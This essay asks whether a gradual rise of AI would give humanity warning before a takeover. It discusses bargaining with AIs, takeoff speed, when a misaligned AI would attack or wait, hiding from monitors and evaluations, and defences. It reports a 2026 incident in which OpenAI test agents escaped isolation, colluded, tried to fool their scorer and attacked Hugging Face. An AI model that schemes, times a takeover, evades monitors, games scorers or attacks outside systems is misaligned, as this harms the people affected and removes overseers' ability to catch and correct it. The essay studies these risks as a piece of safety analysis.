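Workers can lose their jobs without losing their comparative advantage, as horses did. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses must still have been least bad at some jobs compared with engines, but their work no longer paid for their hay and pasture. Charles Dillon observes in *On comparative advantage and AGI* that no law of economics ensures enough jobs for everyone who wants one, and that people still keep horses for entertainment. Horses survived mainly because people like having them around, and human survival could similarly come to depend on whether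 AIs cared slightly about people.

Maxwell Tabarrok argues in *What about the horses* that people are in a better position than horses were when engines replaced them. Engines beat horses by a similar margin at almost everything horses did, he writes, whereas an AI might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists. Such uneven abilities leave room for people to specialize. Unlike horses, people can also use new technology, as farmers do when they drive tractors. He adds that people own the AIs and will spend much of the income on things other people make.

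One commenter on his essay points out that the last of these advantages would vanish in a takeover. Another objects that the number of AIs isn't fixed. Raising and training a human worker takes about 20 years and some $300,000, whereas starting another copy of an AI might take 20 minutes. If copies are cheap, the AI doesn't have to choose between programming and mining, because it can make a copy for each. A third commenter imagines AIs that do every job better than people and run on 10 watts, while a person needs about 100. Each person would use as much energy as ten better workers.

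Tabarrok's argument is most convincing for the years when AIs are very good at some tasks and poor at others, and human manual labor is still cheaper than robots. It becomes weaker as robots improve and multiply. Salib and Goldstein think AIs will probably surpass people at every economically valuable task eventually, but they expect this to take longer than many people assume.

### Compromise while nobody is sure of winning

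Even if people's work were worthless, they could still offer not to fight. In a gradual transition, many AIs might be powerful for a long period without any of them being sure it could defeat everyone else. War would then be a bad gamble for all of them. An AI could get richer by selling its services, and it would have little to fear from people who were much poorer and slower than it was.

Suppose an AI controls 40 percent of the world's resources and has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy half of them. If the winner takes whatever is left, the AI can expect to end up with 30 percent (0.6 × 50), so it does better by keeping the peace. If its chance of winning rises to 95 percent and the war would destroy only a tenth of the resources, it can expect 85.5 percent. People could still offer it 90 percent to leave them alone, and both sides would do better than by fighting.

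The AI could make a deal and then demand more once it was stronger. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Peloponnesian War, which the historian Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens's growing power. People who expected worse terms every year would have a reason to attack while they could still win, and an AI that expected such an attack would have a reason to attack first. A gradual transition thus gives both sides more time to make a deal, but it also gives people time to see that the deal won't last.

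Compromise also depends on there being several powerful AIs, or at least no single one strong enough to win outright. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this in a draft paper on whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. The first AI wins if it can prepare and carry out an attack before a rival is ready to defend itself:

attack time < rival's lag + defence time

If the leading AI's attack takes 30 days, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare is ready on day 18 and survives. If the rival is 60 days behind, the leading AI wins. In the simplest version of the model, how long each AI takes to grow powerful doesn't matter, because it delays both equally. So slow progress doesn't by itself prevent one AI from taking over, and the gap between the leading AI and the next one matters more.

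The two philosophers tentatively think people would be safer with several superintelligences than with one. If each had a 10 percent chance of being aligned, a single AI would probably be misaligned, while a large population would probably include some that sided with humanity. People might also be useful members of a coalition, as small states sometimes are. But they would still be in danger if the AIs went to war with each other or made a peace that excluded people.

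### Legal rights as a way to make peace pay

Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes people and AIs towards conflict, and that giving AIs some legal rights could change this. An AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals differ from the company's, the company will want to retrain or delete it, and courts and police will take the company's side. The AI would therefore have a reason to strike first. They represent the situation with these payoffs:

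| | People attack the AI | People leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks people** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and the AI each gain more by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best choice leaves both worse off. Threatening the AI with legal penalties doesn't help, because it already expects to be deleted.

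A right not to be deleted would help only sometimes. In one version of the model, people treat the AI well enough to give it a payoff of 1,500 and keep 3,500 for themselves, so the AI gains more by obeying than by fighting. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people can't give the AI more than the 1,000 it would get from a war and still keep more than 3,000. People also give something up every day they honour the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will keep honouring it.

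Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. Courts could enforce small deals, such as an hour of computing time in exchange for help with a vaccine. They couldn't enforce a single contract not to fight, because whoever broke it could destroy the courts too. If each deal is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then each side gains more from 1,667 deals than from attacking. Both sides could also keep gaining from further deals, while an attack would bring only a one-time gain.

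The arithmetic leaves out impatience. If the AI discounts future deals, even an endless series of them has a limited value, so Salib and Goldstein aren't quite right that including impatience would generally just mean more deals were needed. For the series to be worth more than 5,000, the AI must value the next deal at more than 99.94 percent of the present one. This requires a yearly discount factor above about 0.8 if it makes one deal a day, or above about 0.97 if it makes one a week. Frequent trade between patient partners could meet that condition, but rare trade might not.

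Even then, peace isn't guaranteed, because an AI that expects people to attack still does better by attacking too, with a payoff of 1,000 instead of the zero it would get by continuing to trade. So contract rights can make peace worth choosing, but each side must also trust the other to choose it.

Salib and Goldstein offer some encouraging evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. In both cases, though, each group still had something the other wanted. Salib and Goldstein's proposal also would not let AIs copy themselves freely, improve themselves or keep their activities private, since an AI could use any of these rights to become much stronger before people noticed.

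The proposal is meant for AIs of roughly human-level ability, with wide margins either way. Trade could do the most good with these AIs, because AIs of middling power may have the strongest motive to kill people who threaten them.

### When one side can no longer enforce the bargain

The main objection to all these arrangements is that a bargain lasts only while both sides can enforce it. An AI could build up money and trust while obeying the law and keeping its contracts, then break them once it no longer feared punishment. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations when fighting them was expensive, and broke many of them as its population and army grew.

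Salib and Goldstein accept that neither side can credibly promise never to seize the courts. They rely instead on trade being too profitable to give up, and concede that their scheme fails if people have nothing left to offer. They also write that an AI strong enough to beat humanity reliably might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Thompson's later games don't need courts, but they do need an AI that wants what people make, so his AI could also lose its reasons for restraint.

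Other AIs might enforce the bargain after people no longer could. They would need secure property to do business with one another, and an AI that let others rob people might worry about being robbed next. Working adults don't usually seize pensioners' savings, partly because they expect to be old one day. An AI might expect newer models to overtake it and want laws that protect the weak. Robbing one group can also damage trade for everyone. A historian whom Salib and Goldstein quote describes how the Portuguese Inquisition took the assets of wealthy merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, because they couldn't recover a loan once the Inquisition had imprisoned the borrower.

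But the Inquisition carried on despite the harm to the country. AIs might also find it easy to protect each other's property without protecting people's, since an AI may one day be obsolete and need that protection itself, but it will never be human. Shared laws are therefore a better protection than human labour alone, but they could still fail if the AIs found a way to exclude people without making other AIs fear for their own property.

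In a gradual transition, bargains between people and AIs could keep working for years. But an AI's honest trading, like its good behaviour under supervision, would be weak evidence of how it would behave once it no longer needed to trade.

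## Whether a gradual rise would reveal the danger in time

Because good behaviour under supervision reveals so little, the gradualist argument works only if some AIs misbehave early, while they are too weak to do great harm. Whether this happens depends on how gradual the rise is, and on whether an AI that wants to take over gains more by trying early or by waiting.

### Measures of takeoff

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano defines a slow takeoff by economic growth, as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, quotes him as adding that output would similarly double over eight years before it doubled over two.

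Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the two measures can diverge if AI abilities grow quickly inside laboratories before anyone sells the results. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and its human researchers directed, checked and revised the text.) Progress could then look slow in economic statistics while being very fast inside the laboratories.

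Even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, would be extremely fast by historical standards. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. If the one-year doubling followed immediately, output would quadruple in five years, about one parliamentary term.

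People might not notice much until late in the process. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily for years without much effect on total output until it was almost able to transform the economy. In a reply to that post, a reader works out when this would still count as slow by Christiano's test. If AIs can do the same work as people, total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, the economy first doubles in a single year when AI output starts the year equal to human output and ends it three times as large. Four years before that year begins, AI output is only about an eightieth of human output. Ignoring growth in human output, the economy grows by 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent in the four years before the doubling year. Ordinary human growth adds enough for output to double over those four years too, so the takeoff counts as slow.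 But a government that welcomed 7 percent growth would have only two years left before the doubling year began. If AI output quadrupled every year, the takeoff would count as fast.

Institutions are poorly suited to either a gradual or a fast rise. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and a co-author, argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If the events of the last century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that his brother's government would have made a much riskier decision if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

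The law also requires some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days in advance. If change came ten times faster, as much would happen in those 15 days as now happens in five months. AI advisers could help officials think faster, but people would still have to read the advice, argue about it and vote.

### Smooth progress and sudden power

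Christiano expects weaker AIs to have transformed the world before any AI can take it over. He reasons that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse AI would have almost as much impact. Yudkowsky accepts that worse versions come first but denies that they have nearly as much impact. He points out that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but never got a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers try to make every AI as useful as possible.

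This is a good reason to expect AIs to become useful gradually. It is less reassuring about their power to win a conflict, because many small improvements can add up to a sudden change in who wins. Imagine a takeover plan with ten steps, such as copying itself to secret computers, raising money and recruiting helpers, all of which must work:

| Chance that each step works | Chance that all ten work |
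|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

When an AI's success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its customers might barely notice the moderate improvement, but its chance of taking over rises from about one in nine to three in five. The table also partly supports the gradualist view, since an AI at the 80 percent level that tried the plan would usually fail, and people would probably find out.

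Power could also change hands before the economy speeds up. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues that the "point of no return", the day when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, might well come years before growth accelerates. Transforming an economy requires new products, new factories and AIs that are cheaper than workers. A single AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be too expensive for most jobs, but it could still advise a political faction. It might not need an army either. If the only people in its way were a few researchers calling for better safeguards, it could win by persuading governments to keep ignoring them.

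European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans by 1700, but world output didn't start growing much faster until around 1850. European conquest is only a rough analogy for AI takeover, and *Against GDP* itself warns against relying on it. Still, it shows that an economic boom is not a reliable warning of a takeover.

The essay suggests judging how gradual a takeoff is by the conditions that would help people respond:

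- smaller failures come before catastrophic ones
- the leading AIs differ from one another, so they don't all share the same flaw
- many people are worried about the risk
- several groups are making progress, not just one or two
- the world is already changing in strange ways

These are harder to measure than economic output but closer to what the gradualist argument depends on. They could all be absent during slow growth or present just before a sudden boom.

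### Acting now or waiting

Weaker AIs might give themselves away through incompetence. They could misjudge their chances, leave traces, or pursue an unintended goal without realizing that people would object. An AI might also attempt a takeover it expected to fail, because it would never get a better chance.

AI companies regularly retrain their models and replace them with new ones. An AI with unintended goals might expect its successor to have different goals, in which case the successor's victory would be worth nothing to it. If all it cares about is the chance that its present goals win, it should act now when:

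*p*(now) > *s* × *p*(later)

Here *p* is the AI's chance of success and *s* is the probability that it lasts unchanged until the later date. Suppose *p* is 5 percent now and would be 60 percent later. If *s* is 5 percent, waiting gives the AI a 3 percent chance of success overall, so it acts now. If *s* is 20 percent, waiting gives it a 12 percent chance, so it waits. The two options are equal when *s* is about 8 percent.

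A slower rise makes early takeover attempts more likely, because a misaligned AI that waits for better odds risks being changed before it acts. Suppose an attempt now has a 5 percent chance of success, and the AI has a 50 percent chance of lasting through each year unchanged. It would wait three years for a 60 percent chance of success, but not four. In a fast takeoff, the better chance may be only weeks away, so the AI has little reason to act early.

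An early attempt would be a very informative warning, but it could succeed. If five AIs each tried with a 5 percent chance of success, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one won, so people would have to learn from the first attempt or two.

The calculation also leaves out reasons to wait. An AI's successor seems likely to share some of its goals, because developers often train a new model with methods and data similar to the last one's. If the successor were just as likely to take over and served a tenth of what the first AI wanted, waiting would be worth almost 9 percent in the first example instead of 3, and the AI would stay quiet. An AI might also do better by admitting its aims and asking for a deal, if it expected people to honor it.

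### When AIs compete with each other

Rival AIs could give an AI even more reason to act early. Some critics of slow takeover scenarios argue that if AIs want to fill the world with different things, each threatens the others. An AI that wants red paperclips gains nothing if an updated version of itself fills the world with blue ones. Every new AI therefore reduces the chance that any particular AI ends up in control.

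A simple model divides an AI's chance of defeating people by the number of AIs that would fight over the world afterwards. In one example, the AI's chance of defeating people starts at 1 percent and doubles every year until it reaches 100 percent, while the number of AIs grows by half every year.

| Year | Chance of defeating people | Number of AIs | Chance of ending up in control |
|---|---|---|---|
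| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 8% | 3.4 | 2.4% |
| 6 | 64% | 11 | 5.6% |
| 7 | 100% | 17 | 5.9% |
| 8 | 100% | 26 | 3.9% |

If an AI's power doubles each year while the number of AIs grows by half, it does best to wait about seven years and then attack. If those rates are swapped, its chance of success never rises above the 1 percent it starts with, so it does best to attack at once. The AIs that improve most slowly therefore have the most reason to be reckless, and they are also the ones people have the best chance of defeating.

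Rivalry between AIs could produce other visible trouble. An AI might sabotage the companies building its competitors, or help stage a minor disaster so that governments slow the release of new models. It might win people's trust by informing on another AI. If one AI came close to taking over, the others might help people stop it. On this view, a slow contest for power couldn't go unnoticed, because there would be too many plots to keep them all secret.

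Like Christiano's argument about wars between AIs, this one depends on AIs failing to agree. One reader objects that the two paperclip makers could agree to make purple paperclips, or split the world in proportion to their strength. AIs might also be able to inspect each other's code, which would make promises easier to trust. They could then share knowledge and wait until they were strong enough to defeat people together, which would be harder to notice and more dangerous.

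The number of powerful AIs may also grow slowly. If each one needs a huge data centre, it will have fewer rivals pressing it to act early, though people will also have fewer systems to watch. So the model gives a reason to expect some early attempts, but it doesn't predict how many.

### Hiding until it can win

An AI that expects to last and grow stronger, by contrast, has reason to wait, because acting early or making its developers suspicious would throw away a good chance of success later. The most dangerous AIs may therefore give no warning, and those that do reveal themselves may be the impatient, confused or doomed ones.

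Yudkowsky argues that an AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if its ability rose smoothly. An AI that could hide only 95 percent of what its actions meant would do nothing suspicious, because the other 5 percent would give it away, but one that was certain of hiding everything could act freely. The second kind of AI might arrive only a little after the first, and until then developers would see a series of increasingly well-behaved models.

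Gradualists can reply that AIs also have to learn to hide, and that the first ones to try will be bad at it, just as a child's first lies are usually easy to spot. Yudkowsky accepts that some AI will only partly understand its situation and will avoid whatever its developers would punish, but he expects the developers to conclude that it has learned right from wrong. Even if they realized what was happening, he doubts they could fix it, and he thinks somebody else would press ahead anyway.

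Much depends on what developers do when an AI lies clumsily enough to be caught. Studying why it lies may teach them something that applies to its successors. If they simply train it until they stop catching it, it may have become honest or just better at lying, and its behaviour alone might not show which.

### The first real test

Yudkowsky and Soares think that even if people saw many warnings and fixed every problem they found, the approach would still fail, because every AI that people had studied safely was by definition too weak to kill them. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book, Kraus (2025) explains that they describe such an AI as "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare trusting the earlier safety methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth.

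In a discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one commenter distinguishes between an earlier period, when people can observe their failures and learn from them, and a later one, when a failure kills them. However gradual the transition, the methods developed in the earlier period still have to work in the later one. A weak AI's failed attempt at takeover would teach people something, but it wouldn't give them experience of an AI that could succeed.

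Transformer's *Book Review* is critical of the book but accepts that the book's demands would make sense if superintelligence could arrive without warning. In that case, it may be sensible to halt development now, because the next training run could be the fatal one.

Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study and the first AI too strong to stop. He suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume a sharp jump in intelligence, like the one between chimpanzees and humans. Without that jump, each generation of AI could help make the next one safe, and safety methods might carry over from one generation to the next.

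The argument doesn't strictly depend on a jump in intelligence, though. An AI only slightly more capable than the last one might be the first with a good chance of winning, as in the example of the ten-step plan, and that alone could change its behaviour. But Kraus is right that the size of the step affects the odds. Engineers who have driven a ten-tonne lorry across a bridge have learned a lot about whether it will hold eleven tonnes, but much less about whether it will hold a hundred. Similarly, a small step in AI capability is still dangerous if failure would kill everyone, but it isn't hopeless.

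Smaller steps also mean more of them. If safety methods have a 98 percent chance of carrying over from each generation to the next, they have only a 67 percent chance of carrying over twenty times in a row. Failures while AIs are weak needn't be fatal, because people can repair them. Once AIs are strong enough to take over, each new generation brings another chance of a fatal failure, unless safe AIs from the previous generation can contain it.

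How capable an AI must be to defeat humanity also depends on the world's defences. An AI that could have defeated an unprepared world might fail against one with secure data centres, guarded biology laboratories and other AIs keeping watch. Better defences would let people study more capable AIs safely, which would narrow the gap between the AIs they can test their methods on and the AIs those methods must work on.

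In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to a critical review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a defender of gradualism says that gradual progress doesn't guarantee that people will be fine. The defender thinks there is a fairly strong argument that they might be, and that the book doesn't answer it adequately. This is a fair criticism, since the book's title predicts that everyone will die. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to build the AI, who needs to know how likely people are to be fine.

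### MacAskill's answer

In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill, who had reviewed the book critically, said he thinks the risk of AI takeover is high but not extremely high. He illustrated that view with a range of 1 to 40 percent, and has put his own estimate between 1 and 10 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that present safety work is insufficient, not that it is irrelevant. MacAskill's main reply is to ask how anyone can be so sure of this. The work would include research done with the help of AIs of roughly human ability, and people might gain time for it by restricting what those AIs could do or by making deals with the misaligned ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that all of this together would make no meaningful difference and that only a worldwide halt would, and MacAskill sees no case for thinking so.

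He also expects a less extreme takeoff than many people who worry about AI do. His best guess is that once AIs fully automate AI research, they will make three to five years' worth of progress in one year. At that rate, the four years of improvement from GPT-2, which could barely write coherent text, to GPT-4 would take ten to sixteen months. He gives a 10 to 20 percent chance to much larger leaps and says he could easily change his mind.

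MacAskill therefore favours trying many partial measures at once, both technical and political, including ways to slow the most rapid phase. He leans towards thinking that slightly faster progress today would be mildly good, though he describes himself as fairly agnostic. It would start the transition earlier and spread it over a longer time, while the supply of chips still limited progress, and society would recognise the danger sooner.

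One critic in the discussion asks how these small measures are supposed to add up to a safe AI or several decades of delay. Another doubts that developers can test AIs in the environments that matter. MacAskill's reply succeeds as an argument against near-certain doom, because a method that nobody has tested against a superintelligence might still work, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about testing. Someone could also accept everything he says about confidence and still think that a one-in-ten chance of takeover is a good reason to stop.

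### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sarma and colleagues report that this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. But METR later corrected its method, which cut recent models' scores by up to 20 percent. Later estimates of the doubling time from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months.

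By May, METR could no longer measure the leading models well. It gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. From 16 hours, a horizon that doubled every four months would reach a working month of 160 hours in just over a year, or in almost two years at the older rate. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and an AI that completes half of them would be far from able to carry out a secret plan in which every step had to work.

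AI developers have begun to measure how much of their own research AI does, which bears more directly on the speed of takeoff. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents had needed human help on more than half of their successful tasks lasting four to eight hours, and OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities.

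These figures show a strengthening feedback loop in which AIs were speeding up the work of building better AIs, though that work would still have stalled without people. Sarma and colleagues also warn that more automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, because companies may need it just to keep up the present pace. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, which have reasons to emphasize how much their AIs contribute. Even honest reports can be wrong. In a METR experiment with AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the tools but believed they had been 20 percent faster. Those tools are now well out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason to measure results instead of relying on people's impressions.

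### How far experiments would slow an AI down

Some researchers expect takeoff to stay slow even after AIs automate research. Sarma and colleagues describe a view on which superintelligence might still be a decade or more away at that point, because the remaining obstacles would be hardware, data or ideas that AIs couldn't easily obtain faster.

Physical experiments are one such obstacle. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models a researcher who repeatedly picks an idea and tests it. Intelligence is the chance of picking the best idea straight away, and otherwise the researcher picks at random. If a strong AI has intelligence *h*, a weaker researcher has intelligence *l*, and a fraction *r* of the ideas are good, the strong AI finds the next good idea faster by a factor of:

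(*h* + (1 − *h*)*r*) / (*l* + (1 − *l*)*r*)

With *h* at 0.9 and *l* at 0.1, the AI is only 1.7 times as fast if half the ideas are good, because even random guesses often work. If a tenth are good, it is 4.8 times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, the ratio of *h* to *l*, however rare good ideas become.

Luuk then simulated research in which each test took a fixed time. A perfect researcher, who always picked the best idea, took 9.4 units of time to finish in a digital field and 902 in a physical one, mainly because each physical test took a hundred times as long. Required approvals slowed clever researchers most, because they lost little time to anything else. In the digital field, adding approvals cut the strong AI's advantage over an ordinary researcher from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

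The model is a useful correction to stories in which a superintelligence invents advanced weapons over a weekend, but it assumes much of its result. In the model, greater intelligence never makes a test faster or lets a researcher learn more from it. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to do both, by using simulations, getting more out of existing data and building faster laboratories first. A superintelligence could also run a hundred experiments at once. Kraus thinks a moderately superhuman AI might still find it very hard to invent something like microscopic self-copying factories.

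Luuk also accepts that the limit is much weaker in purely digital fields. These include hacking, persuasion and much of AI research, which an AI would need to escape its developers and gain allies. Slow experiments might therefore delay new weapons and robot factories by years without delaying the point at which people lose control.

### Whether people could see what an AI was planning

A slow rise helps only if people can recognize a dangerous AI when they test it. Researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that leading models can often detect when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they identify a situation as a test. This makes a good test result harder to interpret, but it doesn't prove that a model has a hidden plan. The model may have learned from its training data what tests look like, and may behave better in them without intending harm elsewhere.

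For example, suppose that half of all new models have dangerous goals, and that a test exposes 90 percent of the dangerous models that don't realize they are being tested. If none of them realize it, a model that passes has a 9 percent chance of being dangerous. If they realize it four times out of five and behave perfectly when they do, that chance is 45 percent, barely lower than the 50 percent before the test.

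Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and this has exposed a good deal of cheating. But this reasoning is becoming harder to rely on. It can leave out what produced the answer, and training a model not to write down bad intentions may teach it to hide them. Models that can do more thinking without writing it down also give monitors less to read.

Kraus suggests using cheap, fast AIs to watch the stronger ones by checking their memories, messages and other output for signs of malice. People could then monitor far more than they could read themselves, and a plot that needed months of preparation would have to get past every check. The method would work less well if the monitors shared the stronger AI's goals or couldn't understand what it was doing.

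In 2026, AI developers and outside investigators discovered several serious unauthorized attacks by AI agents, so current AIs evidently can't always hide what they do. Gradualists can fairly count these discoveries as the sort of early warning their argument predicts. But these discoveries don't show how many other models had similar tendencies and kept them hidden.

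## Whether people could and would act on the warnings

Finding out that an AI is dangerous helps only if people stop it or protect themselves from it. They could pause the training of stronger models, withdraw models already in use, secure the computers and laboratories that a rogue AI would need, or use AIs they trust for defence. Events in 2026 give some evidence about whether people would act in time.

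### Ways to resist

A company can pause training in an afternoon and restart it whenever it likes. A pause keeps the company from finishing a more dangerous model but doesn't affect existing ones. The company can withdraw those too, as long as every copy runs on computers it controls. If it has published a model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone could have a copy and nobody could recall them all. An AI that had copied itself elsewhere would pose the same problem.

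Security can help even when nobody knows which AI is dangerous. Data centres can restrict which systems their models reach, and companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying it and why. In the earlier example of a takeover plan with ten steps, an AI with a 95 percent chance of completing each step had a 60 percent chance of completing the plan. If better security cut the chance to 50 percent for three of the steps, the AI's chance of completing the plan would fall to about 9 percent.

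People could also use AIs to look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them, or to watch other AIs, as Kraus suggests. Developers may have more reason to trust an older, weaker model with this work because it is less able to deceive them.

### Defenders with powerful AIs

In the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, one AI becomes strong enough to kill almost everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences stay much as they are. He points out that the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest could fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

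His main example is airborne disease. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, tests that detect infection immediately so that people can isolate by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects about 15 others on average. The measures would reduce that to about 0.8, so outbreaks would die out. But they would have to be in place nearly everywhere. If they covered only half of the places where people catch the disease, each case would still lead to about eight more.

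Buterin is also more hopeful than most experts about defending against hacking, because developers could use good bug-finding AIs to check their code before releasing it, leaving attackers little to find. He would counter a superhumanly persuasive AI by giving each person, or at least each important official, their own AI to point out manipulation. This AI could be useful even if it were somewhat less intelligent than the persuader.

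He accepts that a biological war with an AI would be extremely dangerous, and that filters and tests wouldn't stop tiny killer drones. But he thinks people could deter an AI without being sure of defeating it. An AI that already held a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of at least partly failing.

Acting on the warnings can work only if the AI does not already control local police and other defences everywhere and cannot hack them all at once. It must also not dominate the news so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. Buterin thinks people can still influence all of these conditions, for instance by choosing locally run security over one national system.

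Buterin's argument is convincing against the assumption that everyone else stands still, but people must also put the defences they invent in place. In late 2026, OpenAI's agents found a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in their source code in February without realizing that it was a security problem. They released no new version at the time, so most users had to wait months for the fix. Buildings take longer to fix than software, and Buterin agrees that many of his measures would be unrealistic on a short timeline in today's world.

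The defenders' AIs might also share the attackers' faults. Companies train their models in similar ways on similar data, and a defender might even be using another copy of the attacking AI. If each monitor misses one attack in ten, three monitors that make unrelated mistakes would all miss the same attack only one time in a thousand. Three copies of one model that miss the same attacks would all fail one time in ten, the same as a single monitor.

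Buterin wants many groups to have advanced AI, because he thinks defence is hopeless mainly when one group gets far ahead of the rest. Spreading AI this way would make shared faults less likely if the groups built different systems, but it would also leave more copies of powerful models where nobody could withdraw them. Buterin still thinks slowing the arrival of superintelligence would make it safer, and he suggests a treaty on the most advanced hardware as the least intrusive way to do it.

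### What learning is worth

Even with imperfect defences, people could survive if they learned from each attack. If twenty AIs attempt a takeover one after another and people learn nothing, so that each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. If people instead learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance, the attempts have chances of 5 percent, 2.5 percent, 1.25 percent and so on, and the chance that at least one succeeds stays just under 10 percent.

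| After each failed attempt | Chance that at least one of twenty succeeds |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 64% |
| The next attempt's chance falls by a tenth | 36% |
| The chance halves, but people notice only every second attempt | 18% |
| The chance halves every time | 10% |

Half of the final 10 percent comes from the first attempt, before people have learned anything. Keeping the rest that low depends on people learning faster than AIs improve. If AIs improved enough between attempts to double their chance of success, halving it through learning would only bring it back to 5 percent, and the total would again be 64 percent.

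The example also assumes that people find out why an attempt happened and fix the cause. People had a chance to practise this after an incident in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

That month OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, on hacking exercises. Design mistakes made some of the exercises impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

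METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the exercises. They had already worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check their methods, so they looked for ways to fool it. The attack seems to have been mostly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined in anyway.

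The attack resembles what the indifference argument describes on a small scale, though cheating on a test is far less extreme than trying to take over the world. The agents broke into a company because it might hold something useful to them, apparently without any ill will towards it. They also cooperated well. Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the investigation, reports in his summary of the same title (2026) that some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. This is discouraging if we hope that AIs would inform on one another. But these agents were hardly rivals, since they had compatible aims and nearly all the activity came from a single OpenAI model.

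People were slow to realize what was happening. The attack began on July 11 and wound down on July 12 after many of the agents' runs ended. METR's investigators don't know why so many ended then. Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, and OpenAI didn't work out until July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May.

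Working out the motive took longer. In late July, The Decoder reported OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the exercises. METR corrected this a month later. The agents already had the solutions, so a company that believed the first explanation might draw the wrong lesson and lock the solutions away.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records of what agents did and thought. They had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. People learned a good deal from the attack, but they depended on AIs to understand it and on OpenAI's permission to investigate.

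### How the companies responded

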